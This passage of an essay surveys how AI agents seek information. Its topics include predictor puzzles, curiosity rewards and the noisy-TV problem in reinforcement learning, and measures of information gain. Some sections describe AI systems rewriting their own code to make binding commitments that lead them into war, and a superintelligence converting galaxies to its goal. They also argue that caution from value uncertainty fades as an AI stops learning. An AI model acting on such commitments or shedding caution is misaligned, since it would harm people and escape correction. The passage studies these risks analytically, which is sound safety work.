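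A capable agent could test its instruments and reasoning on cases where it already knows the answer, so simple mistakes like this should become rarer as agents improve. Deliberate deception may remain a problem, because an opponent can adapt its false evidence to the agent's methods. But an agent that doesn't know it is misreading evidence still expects to benefit from gathering more, so misreading reduces the benefit of information-seeking without necessarily reducing how much of it the agent does.

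### Agents whose choices others can predict

Gallow describes an agent that gives up paperclips to avoid learning something. The agent wants only paperclips, and later today it can hand over 1 paperclip or refuse. Yesterday, a perfect predictor analysed its program and gave the agent 100 paperclips if it predicted that the agent would hand one over. The predictor will reveal its prediction before the agent chooses, unless the agent gives up 90 paperclips to keep it secret. This is a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about making a choice that someone has already predicted.

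The agent follows evidential decision theory, which means it chooses the act it would be most glad to learn it had chosen. If it doesn't know the prediction, it will pay the 1 paperclip, because paying is a sign that it has already received 100. If it does know, it will refuse, because paying would only lose it a paperclip. But the predictor would have foreseen the refusal and given it nothing. An agent that foresees its own behaviour will therefore pay 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction, and end up with 100 − 90 − 1 = 9 instead of none. Gallow says he could make the same points with causal decision theory, the main rival theory.

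An agent that could stick to a plan would do much better. It would let the predictor reveal the prediction, hand over the 1 paperclip anyway and finish with 99. Gallow calls this resolute choice, and says an agent that could bind its future self would do the same. People rarely meet such a good predictor. Software could face these situations more often, because others can inspect a program or run a copy of it in advance. Even so, ignorance is valuable only if someone has predicted the choice and attached a reward to it.

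### Committing before looking

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other driver then has to swerve or crash. Daniel Kokotajlo argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019) that AI systems could face similar situations. An agent that chooses only by consequences gives in once it learns that another agent has made an unbreakable commitment. It may therefore want to commit itself before it learns what the other has done.

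An AI system might make such a commitment by changing its own code. It might learn of another agent's commitment by working out how that agent reasons, so the agent that commits earlier in time doesn't necessarily move first. The danger is that both will commit in ignorance. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullies severely, but they have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying. When they meet many years later, their commitments force them into a war.

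Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replied that an agent can make threats unprofitable without committing first. Suppose two agents are to divide $10, and one demands $6 and threatens to leave both with nothing if refused. The other can accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, so that the demand brings slightly less on average than the $5 from an even split. An agent with this policy has much less to fear from learning about the demand. Kokotajlo thinks rational agents would probably behave sensibly in such cases, but he is not confident that the first powerful AI systems would.

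Nobody has settled whether commitment races have a general solution. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), whose title refers to artificial superintelligence, originally proposed that an agent should avoid simulating its opponent until it has committed, which still means staying ignorant for a while. Its author later reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. Kokotajlo is also not certain that commitment races are a big problem. They require agents that can learn about one another's commitments and cannot easily ignore them. They also give an agent a reason to avoid only that kind of knowledge, so it would still want other information, such as where to find iron ore.

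### When an agent has learned enough

Even if all the conditions of Good's theorem hold, an agent may eventually stop seeking information because it has nothing useful left to learn. The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the example of a superintelligence that wants to eat as much tasty cheesecake as possible. It cannot calculate the best recipe in advance, so it has to try different ones. If it controlled a billion galaxies, it might spend a million years and the resources of one galaxy trying every plausible kind of cheesecake once. When it expected only tiny improvements from trying more, it would turn all the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found and never explore again.

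The superintelligence in this example explores on an enormous scale but uses only a billionth of its galaxies for it. Yudkowsky and Soares describe this as the optimal strategy if the agent's tastes stay the same once it has learned them and it doesn't mind boredom. They call the case simplified and expect the preferences of real AI systems to be far more complicated.

An agent is more likely to stop investigating if it has other valuable uses for its resources. The cheesecake-eater can use each galaxy for more cheesecake, so another experiment has to be worth more than the cheesecake it replaces. Bostrom's paperclip agent might go on testing its 32 paperclips for ever because it has no better use for its resources. An agent that has stopped investigating may also start again if its circumstances change.

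### How much uncertainty would remain?

Whether information-seeking would be a large part of a very capable agent's behaviour depends mostly on how much uncertainty remains that could affect its decisions. In the original treasure hunt, a perfect detector is worth 50 units at the start, 20 after one reading of "A", about 5.9 after two, and about 1.5 after three. A capable agent might quickly reach the point where more information is worth little to it, because it can learn more from each observation and may already know much of what it needs from training.

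But the remaining 1.5 units are the probability of error, 1 in 65, multiplied by the value of the treasure. If the treasure were worth a million times as much, removing the same small doubt would be worth about 1.5 million units. Greater capability could therefore reduce an agent's uncertainty and still make information more valuable, if the agent also took on much larger projects. New abilities would also raise new questions, such as which star to send a space probe to once the agent can build one. Any agent, however capable, could remain uncertain about other agents' plans and the results of very difficult calculations.

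Researchers could test whether the tendency is limited by giving systems of increasing capability the same tasks and letting them buy information at known prices. Some of the information should be able to change the best decision, and some should be irrelevant. If the tendency is limited, systems should ignore the irrelevant information and stop buying the rest once it is no longer worth its price, and more capable systems should stop sooner. The researchers should then let the systems choose their own projects and measure what share of their resources they spend on finding things out. If that share stays high as capability grows, the systems are not running out of uncertainty that matters to their decisions. If it falls towards zero, capable agents may behave more like the cheesecake-eater, exploring for a period and then spending a very long time using what they have learned.

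## Information as surprise

A test like that would measure the resources a system uses to find things out, but not how much it finds out. The best-known measure of information comes from telegraph and telephone engineering. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, set aside the meaning of messages as irrelevant to the engineer. He focused on the fact that each message is one of a set of possible messages, any of which the equipment must be able to handle. The amount of information in a message therefore depends on what else the sender could have sent.

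The surprisal of an outcome is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability:

surprisal(x) = −log2 P(x)

An outcome with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with probability 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. An outcome that is certain has a surprisal of 0. Surprisal is logarithmic so that independent surprises add up. The probabilities of independent events multiply, and taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition. Any particular result of two coin tosses has probability 1/4 and a surprisal of 2 bits, 1 for each toss. Shannon thought a logarithmic measure also matched intuition, since two punched cards should hold twice as much information as one.

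Entropy is the average surprisal of something uncertain, with each outcome weighted by its probability:

entropy = sum over all outcomes x of P(x) × surprisal(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 80% of the time has 0.72 bits, and a two-headed coin has 0. Shannon proved that, apart from the choice of unit, the entropy formula is the only one that meets three requirements. The measure must change smoothly with the probabilities, grow with the number of equally likely options, and stay the same when a choice is split into stages. For example, a choice between options with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 has an entropy of 1.46 bits. Tossing a fair coin and then, only on tails, choosing between two options with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 gives the same three probabilities and the same total entropy. Shannon thought the real justification for the definition, though, was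 its usefulness, for example in working out how far a code can shorten English text (by about half, he estimated).

### Surprise in the treasure hunt

When the treasure is equally likely to be at either site, the detector reads "A" or "B" with equal probability, so either reading carries 1 bit of surprise. A fair coin that has nothing to do with the treasure also carries 1 bit, and teaches the agent nothing about where to dig. Average surprise and usefulness come apart for the other sources as well:

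| Source | Average surprise (bits) | Value to the agent (units of utility) |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect detector | 1 | 50 |
| Detector that is right 80% of the time | 1 | 30 |
| Scanner that never misses a treasure at A | 0.81 | 25 |
| One fair coin | 1 | 0 |
| Two fair coins | 2 | 0 |

Surprisal is an even worse measure of what the agent learns from repeated readings. The readings are not independent, because they all depend on where the treasure is. After one reading of "A", a second "A" has probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 and a surprisal of only 0.56 bits, while a "B" has probability 0.32 and a surprisal of 1.64 bits. Two readings of "A" therefore have a total surprisal of 1.56 bits and leave the agent nearly sure of site A. An "A" followed by a "B" has a total surprisal of 2.64 bits, although it leaves the agent as unsure as it was before either reading.

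### What surprise is good for

The main advantage of surprisal is that an agent can calculate it with only a predictor, which is any program that gives probabilities for what comes next. Calculating the value of a reading requires a utility function, and calculating how much the reading changes an agent's beliefs requires a set of hypotheses about the treasure. With surprisal, the agent can score text, camera images or stock prices in the same way, without anyone deciding what the data are about.

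Surprise can also show that a model is wrong. Suppose the agent believes that its detector is right 80% of the time, when it is right only 30% of the time, and tests it by burying things itself. The agent expects an average surprisal of 0.72 bits per reading but gets 1.72, and the extra bit is a clear warning. The agent has to compare its surprisal with what it expected, because high surprisal alone doesn't show that the model is wrong. An agent with a perfect model of a fair coin still gets 1 bit of surprisal per toss.

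Surprise also depends on the predictor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the first 40 binary digits of pi, which have almost the maximum information on Shannon's measure because they look like coin tosses. A program that recognises pi could predict every digit, so none would be surprising.

### Prediction error as a reward

Surprise was an attractive reward for machines that explore because measuring it requires only a predictor. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to get more of a numerical reward. This works badly when rewards are rare. A program rewarded only at the exit of a maze may never get there by wandering at random, and then it has nothing to learn from.

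The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a reward that a program could generate for itself, and he dates the first version to 1990 (Schmidhuber, 2010). In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991), one part of the program, the world model, predicts what the program will observe next. Another part, the controller, chooses the actions and gets a reward whenever the prediction is wrong. The world model learns from its mistake, so the same actions earn less reward the next time. The controller gets "bored", as Schmidhuber puts it, and moves on to something the model cannot yet predict.

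The idea became practical for video games when researchers stopped trying to predict every pixel. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, added a network that takes the screens before and after an action and predicts what the action was. Doing this well requires picking out the features of the screen that the agent can affect. The agent is rewarded for errors in predicting those features, and can ignore things like leaves moving in the background. The researchers trained an agent to play *Super Mario Bros.* with this reward alone.

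A year later, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested rewards of this kind in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. They defined the reward as the surprisal of the next screen's features, but computed it as the squared prediction error, which is equivalent if the model's uncertainty is a bell curve of fixed width. The agents saw only the screen, without the score. The researchers also removed the signal that a game had ended, because an agent can do well at many games just by trying not to die.

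The researchers used the score only to judge the agents afterwards. In 75% of the Atari games, agents using features like those of Pathak and colleagues scored higher than an agent acting at random. In *Breakout*, where the player uses a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, the patterns of remaining bricks become harder to predict as the game goes on, so an agent looking for surprise also collects points. It also avoids dying, because a new game starts with a full wall that it has seen many times. When two such agents played *Pong* against each other, their rallies became so long that they broke the game's emulator.

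These impressive results probably depend a good deal on the games. Burda and colleagues point out that designers build games to lead players from one new thing to the next, so novelty and progress tend to go together. In a few games the curious agent did worse than the random one.

### The noisy television

By 1991, Schmidhuber had already seen the weakness of his first scheme. If part of the world is random, the world model keeps mispredicting that part however long it trains, and the controller keeps collecting its reward. In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007), he imagined an agent facing a screen of white noise, which is of no interest even though the agent can never predict it. Researchers now call this the noisy-TV problem.

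Once an agent's model is perfect, the average surprisal of an action's result is, by definition, the entropy of that result. An agent that maximises surprise will therefore choose the action with the most random result. In the treasure hunt, such an agent is at first indifferent between using the detector and tossing a fair coin, because each has an average surprisal of 1 bit. After one reading, the average surprisal of the next reading falls to 0.90 bits, while the coin's stays at 1. The agent then tosses the coin, even though it could have learned where to dig from a few more readings.

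Burda and colleagues had not noticed the problem in their games, so they tested for it in a maze of nine rooms with a reward only in the last. Agents that learned from this reward alone never found it, while most agents that also had a curiosity reward learned to reach it every time. They then put a television in the maze and gave the agents an action that changed the channel at random. The agents learned far more slowly, although some still learned to reach the reward eventually.

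Two months later, much the same team found the problem in a game without an added television. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested agents on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game of keys, ladders and traps in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. An agent with no exploration reward averaged 2,497 points. An agent that also got a reward for prediction errors averaged 400, and settled into going back and forth between two rooms. As is common in such tests, the game sometimes repeated the player's last move at random. An agent at the edge of a room therefore could not predict whether its next step would take it through the doorway, so it kept earning the reward for prediction errors there.

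### Attempts at repair

The same paper proposed a fix, random network distillation. A neural network with random, fixed settings turns each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict those numbers from the same screen. The agent's reward is the second network's error, which tends to be high for unfamiliar screens and low for familiar ones. Each screen has a right answer to learn, because the first network always turns it into the same numbers. At the doorway, both rooms soon become familiar, and the agent gets no reward for being unsure which one it will see next. With this reward, the agent averaged 8,152 points, compared with 4,753 for the average human player.

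The repair works for a coin, which has only two faces, but less well for static, because every screen of static is new. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) reports that random network distillation falls into the trap when the second network has to work from the noisy pixels themselves. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) compared an agent using this novelty reward with one that practised reaching a set goal. The agent with the novelty reward spent roughly two to four times as long in the room with the television. But its success rate fell by about 11%, compared with 8% for the other agent, so the distraction harmed its performance less than the time in the room might suggest.

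Another fix tries to separate noise from ignorance. More data can remove an agent's uncertainty about how a machine works, but not about the next flip of a fair coin. In *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021) had their agent estimate how noisy each result would be and subtract this from its reward for prediction error. They tested it in a small grid of rooms with a "noisy TV", an action that filled about half of the agent's view with random values. An agent rewarded for plain prediction error visited far fewer places when the TV was present, while the agent that subtracted the noise was almost unaffected.

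An agent needs a lot of experience to tell noise from a pattern it has not yet learned, and until then the noise attracts it. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) compared several methods on a simulated car in a valley by measuring what share of the possible positions and speeds each agent reached. In the noisy version, one action froze the car and replaced its instrument readings with random numbers.

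| Reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on features the agent can affect | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Improvement in the model's predictions | 76.5% | 67.0% |

The bottom row is the method that Hou and colleagues propose, a version of what researchers call learning progress. With only five runs per method, its lead over disagreement among models is within the spread of the results, but the collapse of plain prediction error is outside it. The features that Pathak and colleagues used are supposed to leave out whatever the agent cannot affect, but here the agent itself switched on the noise, so the features probably included it.

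Hou and colleagues still describe reliable exploration around noisy televisions as an open problem, and researchers still test agents on it. For example, *CIG* (2026) puts its agents in environments where they can refresh a patch of random pixels at any time but cannot control what appears.

### Surprising but learnable

Another approach keeps surprise and adds a condition that noise should fail. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, wanted to define an open-ended system, one that goes on producing new and interesting things. They call the things it produces artifacts, which might be aircraft designs or ways of playing a game. An observer watches the artifacts arrive and learns to predict them. Write loss(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting artifact number T after seeing the first t artifacts. The system is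 open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

Novel: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ with average loss(t, T′) > average loss(t, T)

Learnable: for every T and every t < t′ < T, average loss(t′, T) < average loss(t, T)

In other words, some later artifact is always harder to predict, but seeing more of the earlier ones always helps. A television showing steady static lacks novelty, because once the observer has learned the statistics of the static, no future screen is harder to predict than any other. A television that keeps switching to unrelated random channels lacks learnability, because seeing the earlier channels doesn't help the observer predict the next one. According to Hughes and colleagues, the Go program AlphaGo meets both conditions. During training it kept finding strategies that expert players would not have predicted, and people who studied its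 play got better at playing against it.

How much can be learned from something depends on the observer. A mouse could learn nothing from a series of aircraft designs that would teach an engineering student a lot, and an alien that knew all about aircraft might find nothing new in them. It also depends on how long the observer watches. Hughes and colleagues describe a game-playing agent whose new abilities began to level off after about a month of training, so they count it as open-ended only over that period.

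Detector readings are learnable but not novel by this definition. Each reading makes later ones easier to predict, but at any moment all future readings are equally uncertain. The detector is therefore not open-ended, which seems right for a device that can only answer one question. But the coin is not open-ended either, so the definition is little help to an agent choosing between the two, even though only the detector is worth having. The definition applies to a whole sequence and gives no score to a single observation.

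A sequence that is almost all noise can also meet both conditions. Suppose each artifact is a new detector reading together with a screen of static, and the screen is larger every time. If the loss is surprisal, later artifacts are harder to predict because they contain more static, so the sequence is novel. Earlier artifacts still help predict later ones, because they show where the treasure probably is, so the sequence is also learnable. Hughes and colleagues let the observer choose the loss, so an observer could avoid this problem by choosing one that ignores the screen. But the observer would already have to know which part of the artifact is noise.

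## Information as a difference in knowledge

It is easier to tell signal from noise if an agent has a question in mind, because noise leaves its beliefs about the answer where they were. Information gain measures how far an observation moves those beliefs. The usual formula is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or relative entropy, of the posterior from the prior:

information gain from e = sum over all hypotheses h of P(h, given e) × log2 [P(h, given e) / P(h)]

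In the treasure hunt there are two hypotheses, one for each site. A reading of "A" raises the agent's probability for site A from 0.5 to 0.8 and lowers its probability for B from 0.5 to 0.2. The gain is:

0.8 × log2(0.8 / 0.5) + 0.2 × log2(0.2 / 0.5) = 0.542 − 0.264 = 0.278 bits

So the reading carries 1 bit of surprise but only 0.278 bits about the treasure. A toss of the unrelated coin is just as surprising but gives 0 bits about the treasure, because both probabilities stay the same.

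An agent that is deciding whether to look doesn't yet know what it will see, so it needs the expected gain. This is the mutual information between the reading and the site:

mutual information = sum over all results e of P(e) × information gain from e

The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed this measure in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956). He derived it from Shannon's work and intended it for experiments whose purpose is to learn about the world, not to reach a decision. For a given prior, the measure ranks any two sources, including pairs that Blackwell's theorem leaves unranked. The scanner that never misses a treasure at A provides 0.311 bits on average, slightly more than the detector's 0.278. But the detector was worth more to the agent with one chance to dig (30 units against 25), so the source that provides more information about the site isn't always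 more useful.

Mutual information is also the average surprisal minus the part due to noise. An agent that already knew where the treasure was still could not predict the detector's errors, so each reading would have an average surprisal of 0.722 bits. The remaining 0.278 bits are about the treasure. With the coin, the whole bit is noise. An agent that maximises expected information gain therefore has no reason to watch a noisy television once it knows that the screen is random. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) showed in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* that such an agent does not treat noise as information.

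### Bayesian surprise and where people look

Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi argued that the same divergence is the right measure of surprise. In *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention* (2005), they measured it in "wows", where one wow is a doubling of the probability of a single hypothesis. By this definition, an observation can be very improbable without being surprising. Suppose the detector shows an error message once in every 1,024 uses, wherever the treasure is. The message has a surprisal of 10 bits, but its Bayesian surprise is 0 because it doesn't change the probability of either site.

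To test whether surprise attracts people's attention, Itti and Baldi tracked the eyes of eight people watching 50 video clips of crowded outdoor scenes, video games and television. They analysed recordings from four viewers for each clip, with 10,192 saccades (rapid jumps of the eye) in all. A computer model processed the same clips using 72 detectors for features such as colour, orientation and motion. It kept a set of beliefs about each patch of the image and calculated how much each new frame changed them. They then compared the model's values where saccades landed with its values at random points.

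They did the same for five other measures. Surprise best distinguished the places where people looked from random ones. It scored nearly 20% higher than the next best measure, which was how much a patch stood out from its surroundings, and 60% higher than local entropy. About 72% of saccades went to places more surprising than average, rising to 84% when all four viewers looked at the same place.

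This is good evidence that changes in belief predict gaze better than raw unpredictability does, but weaker evidence about why people look where they do. The model's beliefs covered only simple visual features, and nobody measured what the viewers themselves believed. Surprising patches of the screen are also often places where something important has just happened, which may be why people look there. The model does resemble human viewers in one way, since the surprise it calculates for a stream of randomly coloured pixels soon falls close to zero.

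### Evidence that makes an agent less certain

Information can also mean a reduction in uncertainty, measured by the fall in entropy of the agent's beliefs. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) defines information gain this way. When the agent starts with an even prior, a reading lowers the entropy from 1 bit to 0.722 bits, a drop of 0.278 bits, so the two definitions agree.

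They differ on the agent that starts 90% sure of site A. A reading of "B" should make this agent less certain, and its probability for A falls to 0.69.

| Reading | Probability of the reading | Fall in entropy (bits) | Divergence of posterior from prior (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A" | 0.74 | 0.290 | 0.058 |
| "B" | 0.26 | −0.421 | 0.237 |
| Average | | 0.105 | 0.105 |

Reading "B" increases the agent's entropy, so by that measure the agent loses information, although it has learned that it was too confident. "B" is the more informative reading by divergence, because it changes the agent's beliefs more. Divergence seems closer to what people mean by learning something, but entropy better measures how much the agent still has to find out.

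The averages agree because the agent's present probability for each site is the average of the probabilities it might hold after looking. As *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) explains, a Bayesian agent can expect to change its beliefs but cannot predict in which direction, since otherwise it would already have changed them. Substituting this fact into the formula for mutual information gives:

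mutual information = entropy of the prior − average entropy of the posterior

An agent choosing what to observe can only use averages, so it will make the same choice under either definition. Gureckis Lab's *A Note About Negative Information* (2021) points out that mutual information is never negative. An agent can therefore never expect an observation to make it less certain, though a particular reading may do so.

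The two definitions also differ in whether the values for successive observations add up to the value for the whole series. If an agent with an even prior reads "A" and then "B", its probability for A goes from 0.5 to 0.8 and back to 0.5. The divergence is 0.278 bits for the first reading and 0.322 for the second, but 0 for the pair, because the agent ends with the probabilities it started with. Entropy falls by 0.278 bits and then rises by the same amount, so its changes do add up to the change for the pair. An agent rewarded for each divergence would therefore receive a total reward of 0.6 bits for the two readings, despite learning nothing on balance.

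### Why this kind of learning runs out

Entropy cannot fall below zero, so an agent's total expected information gain about a fixed question cannot exceed the entropy of its prior, however many observations it makes. In the treasure hunt, the limit is 1 bit. The first reading provides 0.278 bits on average, the second 0.182 and the third 0.133, and ten readings together provide 0.935. Surprise has no such limit. On average, the same ten readings contain about 8.15 bits of surprise, and each further reading adds at least 0.72 more.

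This limit applies to what the agent expects by its own probabilities. The agent may have more to learn if it thought the truth very unlikely. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) prove in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* that the expected total gain, given the truth, is at most the entropy of the prior divided by the prior probability of the truth. An agent that gave the truth a probability of one in a thousand could gain up to a thousand times as much information as it expected.

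Cohen, Catt and Hutter used the limit to design an agent that explores less as it learns. The agent usually takes the action it expects to bring the most reward. Sometimes it follows an "expedition", a plan of one or more steps that maximises expected information gain, and it is more likely to do so when it expects to learn more. Its hypotheses are all the environments that a computer program could simulate, and it gives higher prior probabilities to those that shorter programs can simulate. There are infinitely many such environments, so the researchers chose a prior with finite entropy.

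Because the agent has only a finite amount to learn, the probability that it explores falls to zero. But it never rules out any of the most informative expeditions while it can still learn from them, so it eventually predicts the results of all its options accurately. Its performance then approaches the best possible from the situation it has reached. An agent that destroyed itself on its first move would also meet this standard, because it would be doing as well as it still could. The result requires that the agent does not plan further and further ahead as time passes.

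*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) applies similar reasoning to an agent that explores by letting a human mentor choose its actions. The probability that the agent asks the mentor is proportional to the expected information gain from asking, up to a maximum of 1. The agent's expected gain at any time is at least the probability of asking multiplied by the expected gain from asking, so it is at least proportional to the square of that probability. Because the total expected gain is finite, the sum of these squares is finite too, and the agent asks less and less often. The proof assumes that the agent initially gives some probability to the true environment and to the mentor's true way of choosing actions.

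In *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* (2023), Michael Cohen argues that an AI system will not act cautiously just because it is unsure what it should value, though some safety researchers hope it will. If the system expects no future observation to change its beliefs, it will maximise the average of the utility functions it considers possible. Only the prospect of learning more gives it a reason to wait, but the information it expects to gain by following its own policy falls to zero.

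Cohen originally wrote that this happens "pretty fast". Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that the theorem Cohen cited does not establish how fast it happens. Cohen agreed, but thought that the expected gains probably have a finite total, in which case they would eventually fall faster than 1/t, where t is the number of steps. Even a finite total would not guarantee this, because an agent could learn in rare bursts separated by longer and longer gaps.

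The words "along the agent's own policy" also matter, because an agent can stop learning while it is still uncertain. In the earlier example with two levers, an agent with a single pull left takes the sure 5 and learns nothing. If it faced that choice every day and cared only about that day's reward, it would never try the unknown lever. Its expected information gain would be zero every day, and it would remain 1 bit uncertain about that lever.

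The limit on total gain can also be very large. An agent looking for a treasure at one of a million equally likely sites can gain about 20 bits, but one that is unsure of 10^30 independent yes-or-no facts can gain up to 10^30 bits. The theorem implies that learning about a fixed set of questions must eventually run out, but it doesn't guarantee that this would happen within the lifetime of any real system. An agent that kept thinking of new questions would also keep raising the limit.

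### Learning progress

Few practical programs keep an explicit list of hypotheses with a probability for each. Schmidhuber's later work on curiosity avoids the need for such a list by rewarding learning progress, the improvement in the agent's predictions. He also calls it compression progress, because a better predictor can store the same data in fewer bits.

Suppose the agent tests the detector that is right only 30% of the time. It runs 100 tests, knowing the right answer each time, and records the readings with a code designed for a detector that is right 80% of the time. The record takes about 172 bits on average. After the agent learns the detector's true accuracy, it can rewrite the same record in about 88 bits (ignoring the few bits needed to record the accuracy itself), and its reward is the 84 bits saved. The agent can save nothing more once its model is right, even though the readings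 are still unpredictable, and it can never save anything on a recording of pure static.

This is closely related to information gain. *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) describes a 1995 version of the reward that uses the divergence between the predictor's probabilities before and after new observations. These divergences translate directly into saved bits.

Compression progress can also reward an agent for thinking. A file containing the first million binary digits of pi takes about a million bits to store if the agent treats the digits as coin tosses. If it later realises what they are, it can replace the file with a short program without observing anything new. *Driven by Compression Progress* notes that ordinary statistical compression cannot find patterns like this, and that an agent has to search more widely among possible programs. It is hard to know when to stop searching, because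 an agent that has made no progress on a file may be looking at noise or may be about to discover a rule.

### When an agent updates badly

A large change in belief can also be a mistake. The astrophysicist Torsten Enßlin (2025), in *Quantifying imperfect cognition via achieved information gain*, calls the divergence of an agent's new beliefs from its old ones its "apparent" gain. If someone convinces Bob that a coin shows tails when it shows heads, Bob's apparent gain is 1 bit, exactly as if he had learned the truth. Enßlin therefore compares both the old and the new beliefs with a third set, the beliefs that the agent ideally should have reached:

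achieved gain = sum over all hypotheses h of P_ideal(h) × log2 [P_new(h) / P_old(h)]

This equals the gain from a perfect update minus the gain still needed to correct the agent's actual beliefs. Suppose three agents with even priors get a reading of "A". They should all move to 0.8 for site A, but one is too cautious and another trusts the detector too much.

| New probability for site A | Apparent gain (bits) | Achieved gain (bits) |
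|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.119 | 0.241 |
| 0.80 | 0.278 | 0.278 |
| 0.99 | 0.919 | −0.340 |

The overconfident agent moved in the right direction and had the largest apparent gain, but it would have done better to ignore the reading. The cautious agent achieved 87% of the possible gain, a ratio that Enßlin calls cognitive fidelity. An agent that is completely certain of something false scores minus infinity, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability from zero.

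If the ideal is to know where the treasure actually is, the measure also differs between true and false readings. A correct reading raises the probability of the true site from 0.5 to 0.8, an achieved gain of 0.678 bits, while a false reading lowers it to 0.2, a loss of 1.322 bits. The detector is right 80% of the time, so the average gain is 0.278 bits, the same as the mutual information. The ordinary expected gain therefore already accounts for false readings if the agent updates correctly.

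An agent cannot use this measure to catch its own mistakes, because it believes its updates are right. The measure is more useful to someone who knows the answer or can calculate the ideal update, such as a researcher testing an AI system.

### Priors, questions and proofs

Some statisticians dislike information gain because it depends on a prior. The detector provides 0.278 bits to an agent with an even prior, but only 0.105 bits to one that is already 90% sure of site A. *The theory of Information and statistical inference. I*, which Cambridge University Press put online in 2016, aims to measure the information in an experiment without giving probabilities to hypotheses. It had seemed to Lindley that any such theory would need Bayesian ideas.

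It seems right that a measure of what an agent learns should depend on the agent's prior. Someone who has already read a newspaper should learn less from it than someone who hasn't. Some comparisons still hold for every prior. For example, the 80% detector always provides at least as much information about the site as the 70% detector, because the 70% detector is a garbled version of it.

A more serious problem is that the amount of information depends on which questions are chosen. Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer (2010), in *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*, distinguish the information data provide about an underlying quantity from the information they provide about future data. In the treasure hunt, the first reading provides 0.278 bits about the site but only 0.096 bits about the second reading. If the agent's questions include how the coin landed, tossing the coin provides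 a full bit, so an agent that seeks information about everything it might see will again prefer the coin to the detector.

The usual solution is to count only information about lasting features of the environment. In the work of Orseau and of Cohen and their co-authors, each hypothesis is a complete rule for how the environment responds to actions. The rule for a fair coin gives each face a probability of one half, so an agent that knows the rule learns nothing from another toss. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) describes a knowledge-seeking agent's goal as the mutual information between its future observations and the environment. This works well in a theory that covers every computable environment, but in a practical system, the designers or the training process determine which features the agent can have beliefs about, and therefore what can count as information for it.

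Mathematical proofs cause a different problem. In standard probability theory, anything that follows logically from what an agent knows must already have probability 1. An ideal reasoner that knows the definition of pi would therefore already know its millionth decimal digit and gain 0 bits from calculating it. A real reasoner might give each of the ten possible digits a probability of one tenth and gain 3.32 bits.

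One response is to let an agent assign probabilities to things it could in principle work out. Those probabilities will not satisfy all the usual rules, but the divergence formula still applies to them. Enßlin's measure suits this case because he intends it for inference as well as observation. The ideal beliefs are those of the perfect reasoner, so the result is 3.32 bits if the real reasoner becomes certain of the right digit. Another approach is to define information from the start for observers with limited computation.

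### When a physical system knows something

All these measures assume that an agent's beliefs are known, which is easy to arrange for a theoretical agent but hard for a real machine. The researcher Alex Flint wanted a definition of knowledge that would apply to any physical object, without assuming that it contained an agent. Such a definition might reveal, for example, that a robot vacuum cleaner had learned far more about its owners than anyone intended. He tried four definitions and found a counterexample to each.

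His simplest idea was that an object gains knowledge as it comes to resemble its surroundings, as a map does when someone draws in a coastline. But a map in a computer's memory is a series of zeros and ones that looks nothing like a coast. Mutual information avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how the object represents the facts. However, it counts far too many things as knowledge. Light from the Earth leaves tiny traces on the surface of a rock in orbit, so the rock has a great deal of mutual information with human affairs.

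Flint then counted only information in digital states, such as the contents of a computer's memory, and ignored the underlying physical details. This excludes the rock, but it implies that a camera that records everything knows more than a person who understands what she sees well enough to act on it and forgets most of it. Finally, he tried defining knowledge by its effects, so that a system gains knowledge when its actions become better suited to its particular environment. His counterexample is a ship that sinks after its crew have charted a coastline but before anyone uses the chart. The crew seem to have gained knowledge, although it never affected anyone's actions.

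One could reply that the rock does contain the information, since someone with good enough instruments could in principle recover it. That is a reasonable defence of mutual information, but it doesn't help Flint, who wants to know what a system could do with the information it has stored. His last definition comes closer to this, and he could avoid the ship counterexample by counting actions that the chart would have made possible. He would then have to decide how much work a system may do to turn stored information into action. A sailor can use a chart immediately, while recovering the same coastline from traces on a rock would take an enormous amount of measurement and computation.

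## Information as a difference in construction

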